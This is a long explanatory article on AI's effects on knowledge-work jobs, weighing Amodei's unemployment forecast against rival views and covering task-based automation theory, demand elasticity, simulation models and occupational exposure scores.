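# Will AI eliminate knowledge work? The evidence on jobs, and the charge that doubters are in denial

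## What is claimed about AI and jobs, and about those who doubt it

Knowledge work is work that people do mainly with information, such as bookkeeping, programming, legal drafting and customer correspondence. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of it. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, executives and office workers have argued about whether employers will want fewer people for such work and, if so, how many fewer and how soon.

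The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which first reported it on 28 May 2025, paraphrases him as warning that, within one to five years, AI could "wipe out" half of entry-level office jobs and push the unemployment rate up to between 10% and 20%. The closest statement it quotes directly from Amodei describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Many people, including the columnist Ezra Klein in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, now repeat the forecast as "up to half", but the Axios report has "half". Amodei's essay of January 2026, quoted in *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), also has "half", but with the milder verb "displace".

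The forecast contains two claims, and one could prove true without the other. Half of all entry-level office jobs could vanish while unemployment stays low, if the young people who would have held them find other work. The unemployment claim is much easier to check, because Axios does not define an entry-level white-collar job or say how many there are. US unemployment peaked at 10% in October 2009, after the financial crisis. In June 2026 it was 4.2%, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which also traces how Amodei softened and then hardened the forecast during 2026. Counted from publication, the forecast's window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so the forecast has not failed yet.

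### Four positions

Amodei expects fast and broad displacement, meaning that employers will want much less human labour for office work because AI will do it. Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, breaks this view into three premises: within about a decade, AI systems can do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions; employers adopt them quickly and lay off large numbers of people; and new jobs do not make up the loss. The argument fails if any of these is false. If all three hold on Amodei's timetable, unemployment will be far above normal by 2030, and the losses will have begun with junior staff in technology, finance, law and consulting, then spread to more senior staff.

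In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's own economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) model the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. Only the most extreme set brings unemployment into Amodei's range, and then only near the bottom. In that scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the overall unemployment rate as nearly 12%. In the middle scenario, AI is capable of half of all knowledge work by 2030, as Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains, but employers still leave most of that work to people, and unemployment reaches only 4.6%. The model may understate the worst case because it leaves out recessions, including one in which displaced workers spend less and so cause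 further layoffs.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, expects the damage to fall mainly on new entrants. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP and find no economy-wide displacement. But in AI-exposed occupations, those where a language model could do or speed up much of the work, they find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed work. They decline to predict whether this gap will grow. Brynjolfsson went further in a *Washington Post* interview of August 2026, excerpted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*. He predicted that by 2030 AI will be enormously more capable and the unemployment rate will look "unremarkable". He said experienced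 people such as senior coders will still be in demand, but the labour market is "closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers".

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects firms and institutions to slow the change. Tawil counts him and his co-author Sayash Kapoor among those who think AI will displace and complement labour gradually, "over the span of multiple decades if not longer". The reasoning is partly that models invent facts and fail on unusual cases, and partly that employers take years to reorganise around any new tool. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), gives a precedent: firms bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but measurable returns did not appear until the late 1990s, after firms had also paid for software, retraining and new ways of organising work. The second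 argument does not depend on models staying weak, but the first has become less convincing. Daron Acemoglu, an economist whom Tawil places in the same group, told the *Washington Post* that there had been "an acceleration" at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, in remarks that MIT News reproduces.

Guy Berger, a labour-market economist, expects no lasting net loss of jobs. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), he predicts that AI will not cause unemployment as bad as that of 2009–13, or worse, for longer than that period lasted. He does expect heavy disruption, with some occupations shrinking, others growing and many workers taking pay cuts, even if the net change in employment is small. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, offers a reason why work would not run out. In Klein's summary, as people grow richer they spend more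 on services where they value human involvement, such as tutoring, therapy or coffee shops, and workers move into those services.

| Position | Unemployment by 2030 | What else should appear by then | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and broad displacement (Amodei) | 10–20% | Experienced office workers losing jobs as well as juniors | Unemployment still in its usual range in mid-2030 |
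| Damage mainly to new entrants (Brynjolfsson) | In its usual range | Young workers in exposed occupations falling behind; seniors in demand | The gap closes, or experienced workers fall behind too |
| Slow change (Narayanan) | In its usual range | Models far ahead of what most employers use them for | Employers in many industries hand whole jobs to AI within a few years |
| No lasting net loss (Berger) | Possibly high for a time | Many people changing occupation or duties, and new work opening up | Unemployment at 2009–13 levels for longer than it lasted then |

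An ordinary unemployment rate in 2030 would contradict Amodei's forecast but be consistent with the other three. Choosing among those three requires evidence on workers' ages, how employers use the models, and movement between occupations. The three may also be compatible, since the closing of entry-level routes into work that Brynjolfsson describes is one of the unpleasant transitions Berger expects. A calm job market in 2026 doesn't prove much either. Anthropic's economists told Axios that the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, but that their scenarios diverge more sharply only towards 2030.

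### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An occupation is a class of jobs with similar tasks, such as accountancy, and total employment is the number of people in work across all occupations. The US Department of Labor lists the tasks in each occupation in O*NET. According to Lichtenberg, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, points out that there is no occupation on the list for which Claude handles every task.

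Suppose an accountant spends thirty hours of a forty-hour week entering figures and recalculating totals, and the other ten asking clients about odd entries and deciding how to treat them. Software then cuts the thirty hours to three. Most of the accountant's tasks are now automated, but the job remains because someone has to do the other ten hours of work and check what the software did. A week's work now takes thirteen hours, so one accountant can do the work of three. Three accountants would all keep their jobs if clients wanted three times as much accounting at the new price, but two would lose their jobs if clients wanted the same amount as before.

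The first electronic spreadsheet, VisiCalc, went on sale in 1979. Klein recalls predictions of mass unemployment for bookkeepers and reports that the number of accountants instead quadrupled over the next forty years. This is a good example of tasks disappearing while an occupation grows, though an imperfect one, since the predictions were about bookkeepers and the count is of accountants. Tawil gives an example with the opposite effect on workers. A shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and keeps one employee to oversee them, so the job survives in altered form but three of the four cashiers lose it.

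Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. It is not a forecast of job loss, because accountancy would get the same score whether the firm above kept three people or one. Researchers at the think tank Brookings describe several studies that match these scores with employment records to see whether employment has changed differently in highly exposed occupations than in others.

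Augmentation is the use of AI to help with a task that the worker still does, as when an accountant asks a model to explain a tax rule and then applies the rule. Displacement is a fall in demand for human labour in some work because AI does it, whether employers lay people off or never hire them. Augmentation can also lead to fewer jobs. If AI helps ten accountants each do a quarter more work, and clients don't order more, eight accountants can do all the work.

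Anyone who says that AI has reduced employment is comparing actual employment with what it would have been without AI. Researchers can't observe the second figure, so they have to estimate it, often from a group of workers whom AI affects less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, report a 19% gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. If the exposed group had kept pace, every 100 of its jobs would have become 110. Instead, they became 89, which is 19% below 110. Roughly half of the gap is therefore jobs that disappeared, and the other half is growth that didn't happen. Attributing the whole gap to AI means assuming that the two groups would have moved together without it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues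 call the patterns descriptive, not causal.

### Layoffs, slower hiring, lower wages and unemployment

People who talk about AI "taking jobs" may mean any of these, and each can happen without the others.

Unlike a layoff, slower hiring hurts people who never had the job, as when an employer leaves a post empty after someone quits, or takes on six trainees instead of ten. In the United States about 5 million people start jobs each month and about 5 million leave or lose them, by Klein's figures. With that much turnover, a department can shrink quite fast without dismissing anybody, so there is no announcement to report. In the original Axios article on Amodei's forecast, employers first stop opening new posts, then stop refilling old ones, and only after that replace the staff they have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring.

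Wages can fall while headcount stays the same if employers need a skill less and can offer less for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see little of this so far. They find that employment has adjusted rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, knowledge workers' wages do fall, by more than 10% by 2030.

Official unemployment figures count only people who have no work and are actively looking for it. A graduate who cannot find an office job and goes back to university, stops searching or takes shifts in a bar is not counted. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) added graduates who say they want a job but fall outside the official count. This raised the unemployment rate of recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, although neither version of the rate rose significantly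 in the summer of 2026. Someone who is laid off in March and hired elsewhere in April also hardly affects the rate. McCrory could therefore report in July 2026, according to Lichtenberg, both that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened and that unemployment among exposed workers had not worsened relative to everyone else's.

### Denial and hype

Both sides also explain each other's beliefs by motive. Some who expect mass displacement say that doubters are in denial because their income and standing depend on office work, so they do not want to see what the models can plainly do. Amodei put it more gently, telling Axios that most workers are "unaware that this is about to happen" and that "people just don't believe it". The opposite charge is that AI companies sell fear, because software that can replace a department is worth more to investors than software that saves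 each clerk an hour a day. *Apocalypse No* (2026), a business commentary from Prof G Media, puts it this way: "Fear is the product. Capital is the outcome." Amodei answered the charge of selling fear in the Axios interview, saying that sceptics should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right.

Each charge is one of motivated reasoning, which means holding evidence for a conclusion one wants to a lower standard than evidence against it. A motive alone does not make a belief false. An accountant who dreads losing her job may still be right that software cannot do some of her tasks, and an executive who sells the software may be right that it can do others. Nor can one reliably infer people's predictions from their interests. In June 2026 Amodei argued that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. A month later McCrory, who works for the same company, wrote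 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

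## Economic theory: when automating tasks removes jobs

If software lets an accountant do forty hours of work in thirteen, two in three accountants could lose their jobs, or none could. The outcome depends mainly on how much more accounting clients want at the lower price, and on whether people or machines do the new work that arises. Economic theory can identify these factors but can't determine the outcome in advance.

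### Three effects of automation

The standard model treats production as a list of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. For each task, a firm uses either people or capital, which includes software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, so a smaller share of the industry's income goes to wages (the displacement effect). But automation also lowers costs, which allows the industry to produce more and raises demand for people in the tasks they still do (the productivity effect). Some technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with database design and computer security (the reinstatement effect). The change in demand for labour is the sum of these three effects.

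An industry's wage bill, the total it pays its workers, equals the value it produces times labour's share of that value. Suppose a product takes 100 equally valuable tasks and people do 60 of them. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share is 60%. If software takes over ten of the 60, the share falls to 50%, and the value of output has to rise by a fifth to keep the wage bill the same. If five new tasks for people then replace five of the automated ones, labour's share recovers to 55%, and output has to rise by only about 9% to keep the wage bill at its original level.

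Whether output can grow that much depends on how much money the software saves. If it is only 5% cheaper than people on a tenth of the work, total costs fall by about half a per cent, which is too little to expect output to rise by a fifth. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such tools "so-so technologies". Their example is automated customer service, which replaced staff with something most people consider worse and probably saved little. For a given set of tasks, then, a mediocre chatbot threatens employment more than a very good one, as long as firms still find it worth buying.

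Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated these effects for the United States. When labour's share of an industry's income fell by more than changes in wages and capital costs could explain, they counted the unexplained part as displacement, and they counted any unexplained rise as reinstatement.

| Average yearly change, United States | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect on labour demand | −0.48% | −0.70% |
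| Reinstatement effect on labour demand | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity effect (GDP per head) | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Wage bill per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |

For forty years after World War II, new tasks made up almost exactly for those lost to automation. After 1987, they made up for only half the loss. These estimates attribute to automation changes that other measured factors don't explain, so they could also include the effects of weaker unions or more powerful employers. They also end five years before ChatGPT. Still, they suggest that new tasks need not appear as fast as old ones disappear.

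### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

In 2024 Acemoglu used the same model to estimate what AI would add to the economy. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), approximates the productivity gain as the fraction of tasks that AI affects times the average saving on each. The 2024 working paper estimated that AI could do about 20% of tasks and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. It assumed that AI would save 27% of labour costs on those tasks, or about 14% of their total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports the corresponding GDP forecast as a rise of 1.1 to 1.6% over the same ten years.

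The inputs are now out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with language models from early 2023 or before. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'* that by May 2026, expert judges preferred the newest models' work to that of human professionals 83% of the time on tasks that take people about seven hours. If firms automated the full 20% of tasks, the formula would give nearly 3% even with the old savings. Both the 20% and the savings have probably risen.

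The estimate is not reassuring about jobs, though people often cite it that way. Small savings on automated tasks are what so-so technologies deliver, and these displace workers without raising productivity much. Acemoglu was worried about reinstatement. He asked, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" and answered that nobody knows yet.

### How much more people buy when work gets cheaper

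For a single occupation, the productivity effect depends on how customers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by A, and competition cuts the price to 1/A of what it was. If the elasticity of demand is a constant e, customers buy A^e times as much. Each worker produces A times as much, so employment is multiplied by A^e ÷ A, or A^(e−1).

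If A = 2, each worker produces twice as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy only 41% more, so employment falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much, and employment rises by 41%. At an elasticity of exactly 1, employment stays the same. In the accounting firm, where one person can now do the work of three, the firm would need 1.7 accountants instead of three at an elasticity of 0.5, and 5.2 at an elasticity of 1.5.

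The formula assumes that the price falls by the full amount, but often it will fall by less, leaving fewer jobs than the formula predicts. If wages are only half of a firm's costs, doubling output per worker lowers the cost per unit by a quarter, not a half. The price also falls by only a quarter if wages are the whole cost but the firm keeps half the saving as profit. In either case, an elasticity of 1.5 is no longer enough to prevent job losses, because customers buy 54% more and employment falls by 23%. The elasticity would have to exceed 2.4 for jobs to grow.

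There is also little reason to expect the elasticity of demand to stay constant. People who get cheap legal advice for the first time may want a lot more of it, but eventually they will have had all their contracts checked. Suppose output per worker doubles twice, and the elasticity is 1.5 the first time and 0.5 the second. Employment rises by 41% and then falls by 29%, returning to its original level. An occupation can therefore grow for years because of a technology and then shrink, even if the technology improves at a constant rate.

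When the elasticity is below 1, the occupation shrinks, but total employment may not. Clients who spend less on accounts can spend the savings elsewhere, which creates other work. Nobody knows what the elasticity would be for most knowledge work at a tenth of today's price, because nobody has ever sold it that cheaply.

### The tasks that hold a job together

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because software would be better at their work within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that radiologists can now choose from more than 500 AI imaging products with US regulatory clearance, yet they remain in short supply. Reading scans was only one of their tasks. They also compare findings with the patient's history, decide what is urgent, talk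 to colleagues and sign the report. Radiology isn't a clean test, because part of the shortage comes from an ageing population that needs more scans. But it shows how wrong a forecast can be when it assumes that automating a task will eliminate the job.

Jobs may survive for a long time and then disappear quickly as AI becomes able to do more tasks. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job counts as fully automated only when AI can do all of its core tasks. If AI can do a fraction β of all tasks, and a job's ten core tasks are a random draw from them, the chance that AI can do all ten is β^10. AI could then fully automate about 0.1% of jobs when it can do half of all tasks, 35% when it can do 90% of tasks, and 90% when it can do 99%.

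The tasks in a real job are related, not drawn at random. A model that can do nine of an accountant's tasks can probably do the tenth, or soon will, so some jobs would go earlier than the formula implies and the change would be less abrupt. But employers often automate less than they technically could. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway* is about what AI can do, while *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) is about what is worth paying for. Raising a system's accuracy gets disproportionately expensive when accuracy is already high, so for many tasks it is cheapest to have a machine do most of the work and a person do the rest.

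The order of tasks also affects when firms automate them. Each time work passes between a person and a machine, somebody has to explain, check or reformat it. A firm may therefore keep a person on a step that AI could do until AI can also do the steps before and after it, and then automate all of them together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives these sudden jumps in automation from the cost of handing work over. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reach a similar result through a different mechanism. When AI takes over one of a worker's tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which makes those tasks harder to automate.

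A worker's bargaining position can thus improve until software can do the last remaining task, and then collapse. While talking to clients is the only task software can't do, the accountant's time for it limits how much the firm can sell, so the accountant can ask for more pay. Once software can do that too, the firm no longer needs an accountant and won't pay one more than the software costs. Rising pay among people who work with AI is therefore weak evidence about what will happen to them later. Some final tasks may stay with people for as long as the law requires it, for example where a licensed person must sign.

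### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model shows how the total wage bill changes, but not how much of a fall comes from lost jobs and how much from lower pay. That depends on what workers do when pay drops. If employers want fewer translators at the current rate, and translators have no better options, most will keep translating for less. If they can retire, retrain or live on benefits, or if a minimum wage stops the rate from falling, the number of translators falls instead.

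Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the extreme case in which computers can do all economically valuable work. People may still have jobs, and some inessential work may even remain exclusively theirs, but their wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping with computing power that would earn $4 in its next best use, no employer will pay a bookkeeper $5 for that hour. If chips are so scarce, and so useful for finding new drugs, that the same computing power could earn $40, the bookkeeper can still make a decent living, even though AI is better at bookkeeping. How well workers live therefore depends partly on how fast chip factories expand.

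Average pay can also hide a fall in total labour income. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway*, the few jobs that still need a person can pay well because AI has made everything around them more productive, even as total labour income collapses.

Some work may escape this pressure because customers want a human to do it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where a robot might play just as well but people are paying partly for human performers. Imas's examples of tutors and coffee shops illustrate the same idea. This preference helps office workers much less, since few clients would pay extra to have a human reconcile their invoices.

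### The lump of labour

The usual reply to fears of mass unemployment is that they rest on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, published a long version in May 2026. a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, by its general partner David George, accepts that AI will eliminate some tasks and shrink some occupations, but denies that it will cause permanent unemployment across the economy. The argument has roughly four premises:

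1. Human wants have no limit, so there is always more work worth doing.
2. When something useful becomes cheap, people use more of it, and AI is making thinking cheap.
3. People will do much of the extra work.
4. Earlier technologies turned out this way.

The first premise is the strongest. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes expected automation to bring a fifteen-hour working week, but people found more things to want. Anyone who argues that any work AI does leaves that much less for humans is making the mistake George describes.

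The second premise is also true, but it isn't enough to support George's conclusion. People buy more of almost anything when its price falls, but employment in that line of work grows only if the extra demand outweighs the labour saved, which is the elasticity condition again. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some things runs out, since few households want a third car. He calls it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking has run out when so much remains to be done in robotics, space and biotechnology. He is probably right that people will use far more thinking if it becomes cheap.

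George's argument depends on the third premise, which he barely defends. He writes that "productivity gains should increase demand for labor, because labor becomes more valuable". In the task model, that holds only when the productivity effect and any new tasks outweigh displacement, and Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that this is not guaranteed. Cheap thinking raises the value of human labour if the extra thinking still needs people at some stage.

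History supports the fourth premise, but it should not comfort office workers. Farming employed about a third of Americans in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017, and the people who left found work in factories, offices and hospitals. Travel agencies have about half the staff they had in 2000, and those who remain earn 99% of the average private-sector wage, up from 87%. George also says that spreadsheets led to an "explosion of bookkeepers", but he cites figures of a million fewer bookkeepers and 1.5 million more financial analysts. In all these cases, people moved out of the work that machines took over. If knowledge work shrank as farming did, George would be right that there was no jobs apocalypse, but so would those who say AI will eliminate most knowledge work.

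The farming case also depended on conditions in industry. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, labour's share of income in US agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Demand for labour across the economy still grew, because the economy shifted towards industry, which used more labour per dollar of output, and because industry was creating new tasks. With these new tasks, labour's share of income in industry rose from 47% to 55% by 1890. They find no comparable shift towards labour-intensive sectors between 1987 and 2017.

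Lichtenberg notes that Andreessen Horowitz has billions invested in AI companies and reason to dislike talk of lost jobs, but that doesn't make George's argument wrong.

### AI as a tool and AI as a worker

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the amount of work is not fixed but draws a very different conclusion. George writes mostly about AI as a tool that makes people more productive, while Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), considers artificial general intelligence (AGI). He means a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including learning new skills and founding companies. AGI could therefore take the new jobs that displaced workers move to, which tractors could not do when farmhands moved to factories.

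Byrnes argues that two well-supported rules of economics conflict when applied to AGI, which would be both a workforce and a manufactured product. The first rule is that when a population grows, wages may dip, but people eventually find new things to do and their labour keeps its value. If this rule holds for AGI, its labour stays valuable, so chips and robots stay expensive and people can still earn a living alongside them. The second rule is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, the price may jump, but makers eventually build more factories and the price ends up as low as before or lower. If this rule holds instead, chips and robots become ever cheaper, and people have to compete with them on price. Byrnes guesses that human-level thinking would cost well under ten cents an hour.

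The two rules can't both hold, and Byrnes complains that people who rely on one tend to talk past those who rely on the other. Which one holds depends on whether companies build AI faster than AI finds profitable things to do. Byrnes leaves that open in the post, though he sides with the cheap outcome in the comments. He argues that a race between these two processes would make the world economy grow by far more than 100% a year. Most economists would reject such growth without considering it, so Byrnes thinks they have to give up at least one of their principles.

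Readers raised two good objections. One was that human pay could fall relative to the rest of the economy and still buy more than it does now, if prices fell faster than wages. The other was that labour markets are varied, so people might find niches even while AI took most jobs. Byrnes replied that the lasting niches would be those where customers specifically want a human. Those customers would need income from something other than work, such as shares in AI companies or a state payment. Anton Korinek, whose scenarios for Anthropic run only to 2030, holds a similar view of AGI. He told the *New York Times* that with it "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

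George and Byrnes differ more in the kind of AI they have in mind than in their economics. George's third premise holds as long as AI leaves valuable tasks that only people can do and that displaced workers can learn. That fits AI in 2026, which handles many office tasks, though according to McCrory there is no listed occupation in which it handles every task. Byrnes's argument depends on AI that can learn a new job about as well as a person can, can then do it for months without supervision, and has capable robots for physical work.

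At a level between these two, AI can do any office task, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but can't fit a boiler or look after a toddler. George expects people to move up to harder knowledge work, but AI would do that too. Office workers would have to leave knowledge work altogether, probably for lower pay, since so many others would be looking for the same jobs. Total employment could still hold up. This level matters most to office workers, and AI could reach it well before it meets Byrnes's definition.

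### When AI competes for vacancies

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems compete with 300 people for jobs at 25 firms. People come across openings slowly, as real job seekers do, while each AI system without a job reads every advertisement at once and applies to five firms per period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and add positions when they expect a profit. Human wages never change, and firms dismiss a person if an available AI would save more in wages over twelve periods than the dismissal costs.

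With AI priced at 70% of the human wage and an elasticity of demand of 2, unemployment was 4.1 percentage points higher than in matching runs without AI. Firms grew from 250 positions to 312, but AI ended up with about a third of the filled ones. Of those whom firms dismissed, 94% found work again at some point. The elasticity mattered a great deal:

| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment, percentage points |
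|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 (too small to tell from zero) |

In the formula A^(e−1), any elasticity above 1 meant more jobs for people. Here an elasticity of 1.5 means more positions but fewer people in them, because AI fills positions by itself as well as helping the people who hold them.

Unemployment rose most, by 9.2 points, when AI cost exactly as much as a person, even though firms dismissed no one. At that price firms have little reason to expand, yet AI applicants still win many of the openings because they never stop applying. Unemployment still rose by 8.5 points when each AI could send only one application per period.

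This result depends a lot on how Fofanah set up the market. Even without AI, 300 people compete for about 250 positions. The supply of AI applicants never runs out, an adequate AI can do a whole job, and people can't offer to work for less. Fofanah presents the numbers as illustrating a mechanism, not as estimates for any real economy. Still, it is plausible that AI can keep people out of work purely by filling vacancies.

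### Firms that automate away their customers

Lower prices create jobs only if customers have money to spend, and many customers are also workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model competing firms that each decide how many workers to replace with AI. A firm that replaces a worker saves the wage, minus the cost of the AI and an integration cost that rises with each further task. But the worker then spends less, and all the firms share the lost sales.

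If a worker's wage is 1 and the AI that replaces them costs 0.30, each replacement saves 0.70 before integration costs. If displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products, each replacement also costs the firms a combined 0.35 in lost sales. With seven firms, the one that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or 0.05. At one of the integration costs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use, each firm replaces 65% of its workers, although all seven would make more profit if they stopped at 35%. Firms that foresee this still replace 65%, because that is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. A monopolist would stop at 35%, since it would bear all the lost sales.

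The remedy in the model is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on the firm's rivals. A universal basic income makes displaced workers better off but doesn't change firms' decisions to automate, because it doesn't change what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. A tax on profits fails for the same reason.

The basic model leaves out most of what might rescue the firms. Each firm always produces the same amount, so the model excludes the extra production that creates jobs when automation lowers costs and demand is elastic. Owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, and no central bank cuts interest rates when spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax the first two assumptions and still find too much automation.

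Their result reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. Each layoff then adds to total spending, but the firm responsible gets only a fraction of the benefit, so firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because in earlier waves of job loss displaced workers suffered large and lasting cuts in earnings.

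## Exposure scores and tests of what models can do

How far this theory applies to office workers depends on how much of their work AI can do. Researchers have tried to measure this by rating written descriptions of tasks, which produces an exposure score, and by giving models real assignments and judging the results.

### How an exposure score is built

Many later studies build on the score from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They took the 19,265 tasks listed in O*NET and asked whether a language model would let a person do each one in half the time or less, with a result the recipient would find just as good. Each task gets one of three labels:

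- **E0:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1:** a chatbot could halve the time by itself.
- **E2:** a chatbot couldn't do so by itself, but software built on top of it could.

The main score, called beta, counts an E1 task as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. E2 tasks count half because someone first has to build and install the software. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with tasks that O*NET lists as core counting twice as much as supplementary ones.

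Take an invented occupation, a permit clerk at a town council, with five tasks:

| Task | Weight | Label | Weight × beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to applicants | 2 (core) | E1 | 2 |
| Check applications for missing documents | 2 (core) | E2 | 1 |
| Deal with people at the counter | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 |
| Update case records | 1 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Inspect market stalls | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | | 3.5 |

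The clerk's beta is 3.5 ÷ 8, or 0.44. It would be 0.25 if only E1 tasks counted, and 0.63 if E2 tasks counted in full.

A score of 0.44 doesn't mean AI could do 44% of the clerk's work, because the test for each task is only whether AI could halve the time it takes. Even an occupation with the maximum score of 1 might need half its present hours. The score also ignores how long each task takes, so a clerk who spends four days a week at the counter gets the same 0.44 as one who spends four days writing letters.

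Occupations with a beta above one half employed 19% of US workers. But this result depends heavily on how much E2 tasks count. In the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, while up to 49% did if tasks that needed additional software also counted in full. Most of that software was hypothetical in early 2023, so the raters were partly guessing what engineers would build.

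The raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but not most of the occupations, and they usually rated general activities without knowing which occupation each belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier handing over money and an online merchant emailing a receipt. Barbers came out with fairly high exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues call curious. They also had GPT-4 rate the tasks, and it gave the same label as the human raters about two-thirds of the time.

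Scores for years further ahead need more assumptions. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, multiply ratings of what AI can do by an assumed rate of adoption. They project that by 2030, 93% of 236 occupations in fields such as finance, law and office administration will reach "moderate" displacement risk (a score of at least 0.35) in the San Francisco Bay Area. Judges are among the occupations they single out, with scores of 0.43 to 0.47. Their formula puts adoption in 2030 at about 91% in the Bay Area and 69% in New York. An occupation that scores 0.43 in San Francisco would therefore score 0.33 in New York and fall below the threshold for moderate risk, although AI can do the same things in both cities.

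### What people use the models for

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) starts from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and checks which of the exposed tasks people already use Claude for. A task counts as covered if records show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Covered tasks get full weight if Claude does them by itself and half weight if it helps a person do them. An occupation's score, which Anthropic calls "observed exposure", is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

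Suppose the permit clerk spends 15% of the week on letters, 25% on checking applications, 40% at the counter, 10% on records and 10% on inspections. Clerks use Claude to help with letters, some councils have automated their records with it, and nobody uses it for anything else. Observed exposure is then roughly half of the 15% spent on letters plus all of the 10% spent on records, or 17.5%. Beta, weighted by time in the same way, would be 32.5%.

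The real gaps between theoretical and actual use are often wider. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. Programmers had the highest coverage of any single occupation, at 75%, and data entry clerks had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

These figures show that actual use is well below what the ratings imply is possible, but they measure the gap poorly. If programmers used Claude for every task and always stayed in charge, their coverage would be only 50%, because assistance gets half weight. The figures also leave out ChatGPT, Gemini and every other competitor. On the other hand, a task can count as covered even if most people who do it have never tried AI. The 94% relies on the ratings from 2023, some of which look generous. For example, raters marked authorising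 drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

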